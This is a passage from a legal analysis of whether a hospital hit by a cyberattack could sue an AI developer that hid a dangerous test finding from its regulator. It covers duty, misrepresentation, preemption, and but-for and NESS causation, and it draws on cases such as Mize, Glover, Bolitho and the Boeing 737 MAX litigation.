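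The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because of all those steps. The California Court of Appeal reinstated it. The FDA had discretion over what to publish, but it published such reports regularly, so the judges thought it reasonable to infer that it would have published these too. They also accepted that Mize's doctors consulted the database, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset must take the plaintiff's allegations as true. At trial, under the rule in Coleman, Mize would have to prove that the information in proper reports would have reached her doctors in time to prevent her injuries.

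The hospital could probably get past the same early stage in California, but it would later struggle to draw a similar inference from the regulator's regular practice. AI regulators have almost no record of acting on evaluation findings, whereas the FDA has a long record of publishing adverse event reports. Another part of Mize might help the hospital somewhat. The court said that when a company and its regulator hold the relevant documents, the plaintiff need not set out every detail of the breach before seeing them. A developer's test results are at least as hard for an outsider to see as a manufacturer's records.

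Connecticut has gone further than California in explaining why a duty to inform a regulator might protect individuals. In the Connecticut Supreme Court case *Marjorie Glover et al. v. Bausch & Lomb* (2022), Glover lost part of her vision after the artificial lenses used to treat her cataracts moved inside her eyes, a known complication that the manufacturer had allegedly under-reported to the FDA. A Connecticut statute requires a product warning to be directed at "the person best able to take or recommend precautions". The manufacturer argued that this person was the surgeon. The court agreed that it usually is, but said that a manufacturer that stops the information before it reaches the surgeon cannot then insist that its only duty was to the surgeon. A jury could then find that the FDA was best placed to act.

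To win, Glover must show that timely reports would, more likely than not, have led the FDA to order a new label or otherwise get the information to healthcare providers before her surgery. She must also show that she and her surgeon would then have chosen something else. She can point out that the label changed after the manufacturer reported the cases. The Second Circuit later held that Buckman did not bar the claim because Connecticut's own law imposed the duty. In August 2026, a Connecticut trial judge let similar claims about a birth control clip proceed, according to Law360's *Mealey's Drugs & Devices* (2026).

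Glover is probably the hospital's best precedent. A regulator that can hold back a dangerous model may well be the person best able to take precautions, and the Connecticut Supreme Court accepted an order from the regulator as one way of proving causation. The argument is much weaker against a developer whose only regulator is a state office with no power over releases.

A victim who wins the argument about duty can still lose on the facts. Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder* describes a federal case in New York in which the judge accepted that state law might sometimes require a manufacturer to notify the FDA. But the plaintiffs had also alleged that the FDA received "multitudes of adverse event reports", which undermined their claim that the manufacturer had failed to report. The hospital would have a similar problem if it listed everything officials already knew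 about comparable models to show how obvious the danger was.

### False statements that endanger other people

The hospital can avoid some of these problems by suing over the false report itself, whatever statute required it. Two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's earlier summary of tort law, cover such claims. Under section 310, a person who knowingly makes a false statement is liable for physical harm if they should realise that it is likely to lead someone to act in a way that puts others at unreasonable risk. Under section 311, a person who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm when someone reasonably relies on it and the resulting action injures people whom the speaker should have expected it to endanger. Neither section requires the injured person to have heard the statement.

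The California Supreme Court applied both in Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District (1997). Officials at several school districts had written enthusiastic references for an administrator, allegedly omitting complaints they knew of about sexual misconduct with students. Another district hired the administrator as a vice-principal, and a 13-year-old student there alleged a sexual assault. The student had never seen the references, but the court allowed the misrepresentation claims to go ahead. The officials had no general duty to volunteer what they knew and could have declined to write at all, but recommending the administrator without reservation while omitting the complaints made their letters misleading half-truths.

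A risk report that describes reassuring cyber tests and omits the one involving a hospital network is a lot like those letters. This route works less well if the developer sends the regulator nothing, because there is then no statement for anyone to rely on. A developer that conceals everything would therefore have a better defence to this claim than one that conceals only some results, even though its silence may hide the danger just as effectively.

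Reliance is hard to show even when the report is false. The school district in Randi W. relied on the references when it hired the administrator, whereas the regulator in the hospital example read a clean report and raised no objection. If the law required a licence, granting one would be an act of reliance, much as the FDA's clearance was in Buckman. Current AI laws let developers release models without permission, so the developer can argue that the regulator took no action that harmed anyone. The hospital might do better to identify a private company that acted on the published summary, such as a cloud provider that agreed to offer the model to its customers. The hospital would then have to show that the criminals got access through that company.

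The requirement of physical harm also narrows the claim. The Restatement's definition includes damage to property, and a patient hurt because the attack disrupted treatment would clearly qualify. But much of the hospital's $100 million loss would probably be lost income. In the attack on Scripps Health, lost revenue made up more than four fifths of the cost. It is debatable whether encrypting a hospital's files physically damages its property.

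Buckman could still bar a misrepresentation claim if the developer lied to a federal agency. The patients in that case also relied on state fraud law, and the Court held that federal law preempted their claims. A developer that misled federal testers in a voluntary evaluation would have a weaker argument for preemption, because no federal statute would have required or shaped its statements. It could still cite the Court's remark that policing fraud against federal agencies is not a traditional job for the states.

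### Using the statute to prove carelessness

Negligence per se lets a victim use the violation of a statute as proof that the defendant was careless. The victim still sues for negligence but does not have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have reported the finding. In California, as Mize sets out, a court presumes negligence if the defendant violated a statute or regulation, the violation caused the injury, the injury was of a type the rule was designed to prevent, and the victim belonged to the class the rule was designed to protect. The court thought the case clearly met the last two conditions, because the FDA's rules exist to protect patients from dangerous devices.

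Randi W. is less favorable to the hospital on who belongs to the protected class. The student there also relied on a California statute that required school staff to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. The court rejected that claim because it read the statute as protecting children in the care of the person who had to report, and the student attended a different school. An AI developer could similarly argue that its reporting duty was never meant to protect every stranger whom someone might later harm with its model. The hospital could reasonably answer that a teacher has particular children in their care but a developer has no comparable group, so a law on catastrophic risk that protects anyone must protect the public generally.

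The type of harm is harder. The classic illustration is Gorris v. Scott, an English case from 1874. A shipowner had not provided the pens that an order under a disease-control statute required for animals on deck, and the sea washed a cargo of sheep overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but their owner still lost the case because the order was meant to stop animals infecting each other.

The hospital's loss is only a tenth of the property damage that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The developer would say that the legislature was trying to prevent disasters and left smaller losses to other laws. The hospital would reply that a cyberattack is the type of harm the legislature had in mind, and that the size of the loss in any one attack depends partly on luck. A driver who breaks a speed limit meant to save lives can still be liable when the pedestrian only breaks a leg. The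 hospital's argument is persuasive if the hidden finding showed a catastrophic risk, but otherwise the developer may not have violated the statute.

Even if the hospital won on all these points, it would establish only that the developer was careless. It would still have to prove that the violation caused its loss, which requires showing what the regulator would have done if the developer had disclosed the results.

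### When only an attorney general can enforce the duty

Buckman does not directly protect a developer that breaks a state disclosure law, because the duties in SB 53 and its counterparts come from state law. A state court can decide for itself how the state's statute and tort law interact.

The New York and Illinois acts, however, rule out private suits. SB 53 does not do so expressly, but California courts generally recognise a private right to sue only if lawmakers clearly showed that they meant to create one. A hospital that sued "under SB 53" would probably lose. It would have to sue for negligence or misrepresentation and use the statute as evidence of what a careful developer would have disclosed. A New York or Illinois developer would argue that this is still a private suit of the kind the act forbids. The answer depends on how broadly a court reads a ban on suing for breach, and the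 three acts are too new for anyone to know.

Some of Buckman's reasoning would help the developer here. An attorney general, like the FDA, has discretion over which violations to pursue and how hard. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a $100 million judgment over the same omission would make the attorney general's decision look rather unimportant. The hospital could answer that the penalty punishes the developer while damages compensate the victim, and that SB 53 leaves other laws in place.

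The Court's worry about too much information applies less readily to AI developers. FDA staff have to review each application, but a long risk summary on a developer's website does not delay anyone's approval. Liability also could not discourage developers from seeking clearance, since they do not need any. It might discourage some of them from running tests whose results they would have to disclose, which is a more serious version of the same concern. Together, these arguments give a state judge reasons to be cautious about extending liability, but they do not prevent it. A judge who wanted to extend it could follow the Connecticut court, which treated a statute as one possible source of a duty of care.

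Buckman would apply with much more force if Congress replaced the state duties with federal ones, particularly if it copied the device statute and reserved enforcement to the federal government. An express preemption clause could also remove the victim's alternatives. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held 7 to 2 in Monsanto v. Durnell that federal pesticide law barred a claim that the weedkiller Roundup should have carried a cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without one, and the statute forbids states from adding to federal labelling requirements. Dechert, a law firm, notes that the Court did not consider implied preemption, so the decision leaves Buckman unchanged.

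Durnell does not affect a claim against an AI developer today, because no federal agency approves the warnings on AI models. If Congress created such an agency and gave it a similar clause, the hospital could no longer argue that the developer should have warned hospitals directly, and would have to base its claim on the unreported finding, as the patients in the device cases did. Durnell had argued that tort suits are necessary because new evidence of danger can emerge long after an agency approves a label. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* reports the Court's answer that federal law already deals with this, in part by requiring manufacturers to report to the EPA. That answer depends on manufacturers actually reporting, and under Buckman, people harmed by a manufacturer that conceals the evidence may be unable to sue over the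 concealment.

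## The but-for test and the choice of comparison

If a court lets the hospital sue over the missing test result, the hospital must prove that the omission caused its loss, normally by meeting the but-for test. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm "would not have occurred absent the conduct". The conduct need not be the only cause or the main one. The criminals also caused the loss, and a badly defended network may have contributed, but neither fact helps the developer if an honest report would have prevented the attack.

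Even serious carelessness can fail to be a but-for cause of harm. In Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee, an English case from 1968, a hospital sent home a man who had come in with stomach pains and sickness. He died of arsenic poisoning later that day. As Beale explains in *Causation*, his widow lost because he would have died even with prompt treatment. A developer that hides a finding from a regulator with no power to act on it may have the same defence.

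### Which wrong the court removes

A court applies the test by imagining the world without the wrong, so the answer depends on what the court removes. The hospital example allows at least three comparisons.

| Imagined change | What follows | Probability that the hospital avoids the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the finding | The regulator may act, its order may work, and the criminals may find no substitute | 0.42 |
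| The developer does not release the model | The criminals need a substitute | About 0.75 |
| The developer never runs the test | Nobody knows of the danger, and the release goes ahead | About 0 |

The hospital would like to compare its loss with a world in which the developer never released the model, because the hospital would then win easily. The developer would prefer a comparison with a world in which it never ran the test, because it would then have had nothing to report and the hospital would still have lost the same $100 million.

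Neither comparison suits a concealment claim, because the hospital is not complaining about the release or the test. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, stress that the legal question is whether the injury is linked to the wrongful aspect of the defendant's conduct, not to the conduct as a whole. In *Phethean-Hubble v Coles* (2012), a driver going five miles an hour over the limit hit and badly injured the claimant. The English Court of Appeal considered what would have happened if the driver had been going at a safe speed, not if the driver had not driven at all.

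An older shipping case, The Empire Jamaica, shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. The owners sent a ship to sea with an officer who did not hold the proper licence, and the ship was in a collision after the officer fell asleep. The collision would not have happened without the voyage. But the officer was generally competent, and having a licence would not have kept the officer awake, so the missing licence did not cause the collision.

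This strictness prevents any flaw in a report from making the developer liable for everything its model does. Suppose a developer left a biological finding out of its report and criminals then used the model for a cyberattack. If the court compared what happened with a world in which the model did not exist, the developer would have to pay for the attack, although the missing finding had nothing to do with computers. A comparison with a world in which the model was never tested would instead make liability too narrow. It removes the test, which was lawful and useful, while leaving the regulator as ignorant as before. Where the law requires the test, it also replaces one breach with another.

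The court changes only the breach and its effects. It has to imagine the same regulator, with the staff and powers it had at the time, and the same criminals with the same alternatives. The hospital cannot rely on a law that came into force later, but it can count any change the report itself would have caused, including a decision by the developer to delay the release rather than report such an alarming result.

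This still leaves some room for argument, because a developer can often comply with a disclosure duty in more than one way. The developer might say that it could lawfully have reported the hospital finding in one bland sentence, which the regulator would probably have ignored. The hospital would reply that the court should imagine the report this developer would have written if it had been honest. The hospital's approach seems better where the company's engineers had already drafted a frank account and someone removed it. Without such a draft, the court may have to decide how much detail the duty required.

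### Multiplying the links

The probability that the regulator would have acted and its order would have worked is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Multiplying this by the 0.75 probability that the criminals would have found no substitute gives 0.42. An honest report would probably not have saved the hospital, so the hospital recovers nothing.

With slightly better evidence, the three figures might rise by at most 0.1 each, to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product would then be 0.576, and the hospital would recover the full $100 million. The but-for test itself is all-or-nothing, but courts sometimes compensate a lost chance in proportion to its size.

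The more links a causal chain has, the more probable each link must be. If three links are equally probable, each must be above about 0.79 for their product to exceed 0.5. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, calculate that with four links each must be above 0.84, and with ten, about 0.93. The hospital may do best to concentrate on one link. If it could raise the probability of regulatory action from 0.7 to 0.84 without changing the others, it would narrowly win.

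The hospital should also check whether it has counted every way a report could have protected it. The figure of 0.42 covers only an order from the regulator. Suppose that without an order there was still an even chance that the developer would have fixed the model voluntarily, perhaps because officials had started asking questions. If that fix would have worked as well as an order, it adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.09. This brings the total to 0.51, which is more than one half, so the hospital would now win.

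### Whether to ask about each link separately

Each of the three links is more likely than not, so the hospital's lawyers might ask the jury to decide them one at a time and win on all three. Evidence scholars have argued for decades about a similar puzzle, the conjunction problem. In Schwartz and Sober's version, a plaintiff proves negligence and causation to a probability of 0.6 each. If the two are independent, the probability of both is only 0.36, so the plaintiff wins only if the jury assesses the elements separately.

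According to *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, American law lets a plaintiff win by proving one element to a probability of 0.7 and another to 0.6. Schwartz and Sober disagree. They found that most states' jury instructions make proof of each element necessary but not sufficient, so a jury can still reject a claim that is improbable overall. Irvine notes, however, that some states' instructions contain the conjunction problem.

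Schwartz and Sober also think the problem looks worse than it is because scholars often multiply the wrong probabilities. The elements of a claim usually support each other. A careless person is more likely to have caused an injury than a careful one, so the probability of one element should be calculated taking the other as given. If the probability of carelessness given causation is 0.95, the probability of causation needs to be only slightly above 0.526 for that of the whole claim to exceed 0.5. The hospital's figures are already conditional in this way, so they should not be raised again for this reason.

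Most of this debate doesn't affect the hospital's case, because its three links all belong to one element, causation. Even a judge who refuses to multiply across elements has to decide whether causation is more likely than not, and here its probability is 0.42. Deciding each link separately would lead to strange results. With three links at 0.51 each, the hospital would win even though an honest report had only about a 13% chance of protecting it.

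The answer would also depend on how the lawyers divided up the story. Schwartz and Sober point out that splitting an element into parts does not change the evidence, so it cannot change the probability of the whole. Suppose the developer divides the regulator's response, which has a probability of 0.7, into reading the report in time (0.95), taking it seriously (0.9) and agreeing on an order (0.82). The product is still about 0.7, although three steps sound more doubtful than one. The last figure is high because officials who have read a report and taken it seriously are much more likely to issue an order than officials in general. Whenever the developer lists a dozen things that had to happen and calls the claim speculative, the hospital should insist that splitting up the response does not make it less probable.

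*Common Sense on Standards of Proof* also discusses an alternative to multiplication, the MIN rule, under which a combined claim is as credible as its least credible part. The hospital's case would then rate 0.7 and succeed. The rule has some appeal for past facts, where the uncertainty comes from gaps in the evidence. It works badly for a series of decisions that could each have gone either way, because thirty decisions rated 0.7 each would together be as credible as one alone.

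In practice, jurors rarely multiply probabilities, so the wording of the question may decide the case. A hospital would want a verdict form with a separate question for each link in the causal chain, while a developer would want a single question asking whether an honest report would have prevented the loss.

### What the regulator would have done and what it should have done

The 0.7 is a prediction of how the regulator would have behaved, but the hospital might do better to argue about what the regulator should have done. The leading English case on the difference is Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), which the barrister Martin Spencer (1998) describes in *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority*.

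Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup. A senior nurse twice telephoned the registrar, the doctor responsible for him, because Patrick was having trouble breathing, but no doctor came. He then had a cardiac arrest that caused catastrophic brain damage, and he later died. Only inserting a breathing tube beforehand would have prevented the arrest. The registrar testified that she would not have inserted one even if she had come, and the trial judge believed her.

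His family could still have won by proving that it would have been negligent not to insert the tube. Five experts thought any competent doctor would have inserted it after the second episode. Three disagreed, and the judge could not dismiss the view of the most impressive of them as illogical, since the procedure itself carries risks for a child. The House of Lords ruled for the health authority. A claimant in such a case can therefore succeed by showing either that the doctor would have taken the necessary step or that proper care required it. Otherwise a defendant could excuse one breach of duty by saying that it would have committed another. The English Court of Appeal had taken the same approach in *Joyce v Merton, Sutton and Wandsworth Health Authority* (1996).

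The doctor in Bolitho worked for the defendant, but a regulator is independent of the developer. Wright v Cambridge Medical Group (2011) is closer on this point. A family doctor's practice sent a child to hospital about two days late, the hospital then negligently delayed her treatment, and she was left with a permanent hip injury. The practice argued that its delay made no difference because the hospital would have treated her badly anyway.

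A majority of the Court of Appeal rejected this. As Mackenzie explains in *clinical negligence*, the court presumed that the hospital would have treated the child competently if she had arrived on time, and the practice had not produced the evidence to rebut that presumption. The judges also reasoned that the practice had deprived her of an opportunity for proper treatment. If the hospital had failed her after a prompt referral, she could have claimed compensation from it.

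If a court similarly presumed that regulators would act competently, and no competent regulator would have allowed the model's release, the first link would rise from 0.7 to 1. The total would then be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the hospital would win. A developer could not defend itself by proving that the officials were lazy or incompetent.

Courts probably would not go that far. The child in the Cambridge case could have sued the hospital, but victims can rarely sue a regulator for failing to act, so the developer did not deprive anyone of a valuable claim. A court might instead presume that the regulator was competent and let the developer offer evidence that it was slow or timid.

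The regulator's discretion is probably a bigger obstacle. A regulator with the power to order a developer to hold back a model usually has no duty to do so. Officials could reasonably decide to wait for more tests, particularly if the finding came from a simulated network with no active defenders, just as some good doctors would not have inserted the tube. The hospital could use this argument only if the finding was so alarming that every reasonable regulator would have acted. The argument would fail under the three state acts, since officials cannot be negligent for not using a power they lack.

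Spencer criticised Bolitho because the registrar, if she had come, might have noticed something that changed her mind. Similarly, a regulator that read an honest report might have tested the model itself and found something worse. The original finding may therefore understate the case for an order, although the hospital would need evidence of what further tests would have shown.

### When the criminals could have used a rival's model

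The third link in the example leaves a 0.25 probability that the criminals would have done the same harm by other means, most obviously with a rival's model. To rely on that possibility, the developer should have to show not only that a comparable model existed but also that the criminals could have gained access to it, defeated its safeguards and attacked the same hospital with similar success.

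This defence gets stronger as dangerous capabilities spread. Even with the more favourable figures of 0.8 and 0.9 for the first two links, the hospital loses once the probability of a successful substitute exceeds about 0.31. A developer that conceals a danger when its model is well ahead of the others therefore faces much more legal risk than one that conceals the same danger a year later. By December 2026, a developer sued by the hospital could have pointed to the two OpenAI models that did well in the British tests.

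A related difficulty arises if reporting the results would only have delayed the release. In Chester v Afshar (2004), a surgeon failed to warn a patient that an operation carried a 1 to 2 percent risk of nerve damage, and the damage occurred. With a proper warning she would have taken time to think, but she could not show that she would never have had the operation, and the risk would have been the same later. The House of Lords narrowly allowed her claim, while accepting that this departed from ordinary causation principles. Lord Hoffmann, dissenting, compared her to a gambler who says that a warning about the odds at roulette would have made them come back next week.

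The hospital has a somewhat better argument than Chester's patient if a delay would have given it time to improve its defences. If a month's delay would only have changed which hospital the criminals attacked, the hospital would face Lord Hoffmann's objection. English courts have since applied Chester narrowly, as Beale shows, so the hospital should not depend on Chester.

### Multiple sufficient causes and the NESS test

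It may seem wrong that a hypothetical attack could excuse the developer for a real one. The standard legal example of this kind of problem is two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, that merge and burn it down. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so the but-for test implies that neither caused the damage.

Under Section 27 of the Restatement (Third), as reproduced by Open Casebook, if several acts occur and each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm "at the same time", each counts as a factual cause. Both people who started the fires are then liable. Sebok writes in *Damages* that a newer part of the Restatement makes both liable for all or part of the damages when both causes were wrongful.

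The fires are *duplicative* causes, because both contribute to the harm. A cause is *pre-empted* if something else produces the harm before it can contribute. In Wright and Puppe's example, a person drinks a fatal dose of poison and is beheaded with an axe before the poison takes effect. The poisoner did not kill the victim, although the victim would have died within hours anyway. If the second fire arrives after the house has burned down, it is pre-empted too.

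Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a more general approach in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, and Richard Wright developed it in 1985 as the NESS test (*necessary element of a sufficient set*). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient to produce the harm, and the set would not be sufficient without it. In the case of the two fires, one set contains the first fire, oxygen and a house that can burn, and another contains the second fire instead of the first, so both fires are causes. The late fire belongs to no such set because the house has already been destroyed when it arrives.

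NESS also works for combinations that neither the but-for test nor the wording of section 27 covers. If three directors vote for a harmful measure that needs two votes, no single vote is necessary or sufficient to pass it. But each vote is a necessary part of a pair that is sufficient, so all three votes are causes under NESS.

NESS lets the hospital set aside the possibility that the criminals would have used a rival's model. They used this developer's model, and an attack with another one was only a pre-empted possibility. Leaving out the third link raises the hospital's probability from 0.42 to 0.56. Wright and Puppe would still let a defendant avoid liability if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway for a reason nobody is legally responsible for, but a 0.25 chance of another criminal attack is far below near-certainty.

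A hospital would be unwise to rest its whole case on the NESS test, because courts have been cautious about it. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that courts increasingly accept the test once they learn of it. But *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* notes that an earlier article by Wright cited no court that had expressly used it. Garmisa (2021) reports that Massachusetts's highest court decided in 2021 to keep the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

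### Why omissions are harder

Concealment harms the hospital only because something else fails to happen, unlike a fire, which damages a house directly. Wright explains in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* that an omission usually contributes to a result through the failure of a process that would have prevented that result. For the hospital, that process required an honest report, officials who took it seriously, and an order that worked.

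This weakens the argument about the rival's model. If an omission counts only when the missing process would have prevented the harm, the developer can reply that an order against its own model would not have prevented it, because the criminals would have switched to the rival's. The third link then matters again.

It is also unclear what to do when more than one step is missing. If a mechanic forgets to repair a car's brakes and the driver never tries to stop, either failure is enough for a crash, but it seems odd to blame the crash on brakes that nobody pressed. Neyers (2004), in *Loss of a Chance et al*, summarises Wright's view that one omission can pre-empt another in this way. In cases about failures to warn or screen, Wright thinks a third party's failure to act pre-empts the defendant's possible negligence.

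By that reasoning, a developer could argue that the regulator's passivity pre-empted the developer's silence. But the driver actually failed to brake, whereas the regulator never had a report to ignore. The NESS test considers only conditions that actually existed, and the regulator never responded to an honest report. A court could treat the regulator's lack of staff or cautious habits as existing conditions, but to decide whether they would have made the report ineffective, the court would still have to work out what the regulator would have done.

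### Several developers that hide the same finding

Suppose three developers each discover that their models can attack hospitals, and all three leave this finding out of their reports. Whether each omission is a cause depends on how the regulator would have responded to more than one report.

If a single honest report would have prompted checks of every similar model, the ordinary but-for test is enough to establish causation. Any one of the three developers could have prevented the hospital's loss by reporting, so all three omissions caused it. The two developers whose models the criminals never used would probably argue that their duty was to prevent harm from their own models, and that the hospital's loss falls outside the scope of their liability.

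Suppose instead that the regulator would have dismissed one report as a mistake but acted on two. No developer could have prevented the attack by reporting alone, so none of their omissions is a but-for cause. Section 27, read literally, does not cover them either, because no omission was enough alone to keep the regulator from acting. If the other two developers had reported, it would have acted. NESS treats all three omissions as causes, as it does the three directors' votes, because any two were enough. Wright and Puppe think the official comments on section 27 come closer to this result than its text does. With only two developers, section 27 would cover both omissions, since either one would have kept the regulator from acting even if the other developer had reported.

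The hardest version is where the regulator would have stopped only the models it was told about. The criminals used developer A's model. If A had reported its finding, they would have switched to developer B's model, which was available only because B had also hidden its finding. A can then argue that its omission made no difference, and B can argue that nobody used its model.

Section 27 might make both A and B causes, which seems too harsh on B. The attack with B's model never happened, so B is more like the person who started the late fire. But A should not escape liability just because a competitor was equally dishonest. In the Cambridge case, the court thought it could not be right for successive wrongdoers each to avoid liability by blaming the other. A court that applied that principle here would assume that B had also reported honestly. If B's model was the only realistic substitute,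 the third link would then rise to 1 and the overall probability to 0.56, so the hospital would win its claim against A.

If B had reported its finding and the regulator had allowed the release, A could still rely on B's model as a lawful alternative. The hospital's claim against A would then return to 0.42 and fail, even though A had hidden the same finding.

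## How courts decide what a regulator would have done

The calculations so far have used an invented probability of 0.7 that the regulator would have acted on an honest report, but a real court would need evidence. In 2022 an American judge had to decide what aviation officials would have done if Boeing had told them the truth about the 737 MAX. In drug litigation, by contrast, companies have tried to prove that officials would have refused to act.

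### What Boeing hid

Before American airlines could fly the 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether it was airworthy and how much extra training pilots of older 737s would need. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, a separate team within the FAA, set the training level, which ranges from A, the lightest, to E. Pilots can complete Level B on a tablet in a few hours, while higher levels may require expensive sessions in a flight simulator. Boeing wanted Level B, and one of its chief technical pilots thought anything higher could cost the company and its customers tens of millions of dollars.

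The new plane's engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. At first MCAS activated only in a sharp high-speed turn that no airline pilot would make with passengers on board. After June 2015 Boeing extended it to much lower speeds, so it could activate during take-off and landing. According to prosecutors, two employees who served as chief technical pilot at different times hid this change from the Evaluation Group. In July 2017 the group set the training at Level B in a report that did not mention MCAS.

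A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people in total. MCAS had activated on both flights.

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the families of people killed in the crashes. Prosecutors had not consulted the families, who went to court under the Crime Victims' Rights Act. The act gives anyone "directly and proximately harmed" by a federal crime certain rights, including the right to confer with prosecutors. To decide whether the families qualified, the judge had to determine whether the planes would have crashed if Boeing had been honest with the FAA.

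### From the concealment to the crashes

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for the families on 21 October 2022 in its *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022). The court applied the but-for test on the balance of probabilities and traced the effects of an honest disclosure through four steps.

The judge first found that the Evaluation Group would have required Level D training, which involves a simulator, if it had known that MCAS could activate at low speeds. The evidence included facts Boeing had admitted and the expert opinions of Christopher Keyes, a pilot and flight instructor who had held several posts at the FAA, and Vickie Norton, a pilot trained in how to recover when MCAS activates by mistake. The judge also relied on the fact that the group ordered Level D once it had all the relevant information.

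The group removed every reference to MCAS from its report because Boeing employees said that the software would not activate in normal flight. American manuals and training materials followed the report, so they left MCAS out too. If the employees had been honest, the group would have restored MCAS to the report, and the manuals and training materials would have included it.

Neither airline was American, so the families also had to show that the FAA's decision would have changed training abroad. Norton testified that foreign regulators and airlines treat the FAA as the "gold standard" and follow its lead. Boeing had itself written in a message that "most countries defer to what the FAA does". It had also told Ethiopian Airlines in 2014 that the airline's pilots would need no more than Level B training.

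Finally, better training had to make a difference in the cockpit. Norton thought that properly trained pilots could have landed both planes by using switches that override MCAS. An earlier flight of the same Lion Air plane provided an unusually good comparison. MCAS had malfunctioned in the same way, and that crew landed safely after a third pilot helped them use the switches.

The judge did not assign a probability to any of these steps. An argument that depends on four steps needs strong evidence for each, and the families had it partly because nobody presented opposing evidence.

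### Three principles and several rejected excuses

The judge supported the finding with three principles from an article by the tort scholar David Robertson. A court can usually find but-for causation where the defendant broke a rule designed to prevent the type of harm that followed. Causation is also likely where the conduct increased a danger and the harm was a natural result of that danger, or where people would ordinarily expect the conduct to lead to the harm that happened. Here, the ban on deceiving safety regulators exists to prevent disasters, the deception made poor training more likely, and anyone would expect poorly trained pilots to be more likely to crash.

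The hospital could cite the same principles, but they would not prove much alone. Hiding a finding from a regulator increases the danger only if the regulator would have acted on it, which is the point in dispute. In Boeing's case, other evidence had already settled that point.

Although the Justice Department had brought the charge, it argued against the families on causation. It pointed out that the Lion Air plane had an incorrectly installed sensor and unresolved maintenance problems. The judge replied that an accident can have several but-for causes. The department also argued that Boeing's employees did not know how the low-speed version of MCAS might behave in practice, but that did not matter because they could foresee the general danger of lying to the people who set pilot training.

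The department had a better argument about the Ethiopian crash. By then everyone in aviation knew that MCAS might have contributed to the first crash, and the FAA had issued an emergency directive that included some instructions for deactivating it. The judge was not persuaded that the Ethiopian pilots had all the information they needed, because Boeing's employees had kept misleading the FAA during its investigation. This is probably the weakest part of the ruling, since the directive already contained some of what better training would have taught pilots. An AI developer could make a similar argument if officials had learned about part of the danger from another source before the attack.

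### Why the ruling may not help other victims much

The evidence was one-sided. Boeing and the Justice Department disputed the legal consequences of the facts but did not contradict the facts. They also made no formal objection to the experts under *Daubert*, the Supreme Court decision that requires federal judges to check whether an expert's methods are reliable, so the judge treated any such objection as waived. A developer facing a $100 million claim would object and hire its own experts.

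The families also wanted only the rights of crime victims, whereas the hospital wants damages. Their claim rested on a federal statute, so the judge did not have to consider whether Buckman would bar a state-law suit over a lie to a federal agency. A ruling by one federal trial judge also does not bind other courts.

The regulators' duties also differ. The Evaluation Group had to choose a training level before American airlines could fly the plane, so the judge only had to decide which level the group would have chosen. An AI regulator that receives a risk report may not have to decide anything, so the hospital must show both that officials would have opened an inquiry and how it would have ended.

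*Defining “Victim” Through Harm* (Cassell and Morris, 2024) argues that the ruling correctly treats people as victims if a crime harmed them, even if they were not its target. Cassell represented families in the case, so he is hardly neutral. The argument is mainly about the meaning of "victim", and would help the hospital only indirectly.

### How the Boeing cases ended

The families gained little from the finding. In February 2023 the same judge held that the Justice Department had violated their right to confer, but that a court had no power to rewrite its agreement with Boeing. In May 2024 the department found Boeing in breach of the agreement for failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme, according to its case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed not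 to prosecute in return for about $1.1 billion in payments and other commitments.

The judge reluctantly dismissed the charge against Boeing on 6 November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) agreed with the families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. It called the department's worry about losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession. A jury had acquitted one of the technical pilots, but that pilot's main defence was that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's wider failings. The judge nevertheless concluded that a court may not refuse a dismissal just because it disagrees with the prosecutor about the public interest.

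The families lost again on 31 March 2026, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, leaving nothing in it to challenge. They found that prosecutors had consulted the families properly about the 2025 deal, and that the victims' statute gave the court no power to review the dismissal. Their summary of the facts attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS, which is consistent with the 2022 ruling, but they did not review the finding about what the FAA would have done.

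The civil suits did not test it either. In November 2021 Boeing admitted that it had produced a plane with "an unsafe condition" that was a proximate cause of the families' losses in the Ethiopian crash, as AviationPros' *Boeing accepts sole responsibility for 737 MAX crashes* reported. Boeing also agreed that the pilots were not at fault. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021) then limited any trial between Boeing and the participating families to compensatory damages and ended discovery on liability, so these families could no longer demand documents and testimony about who was to blame.

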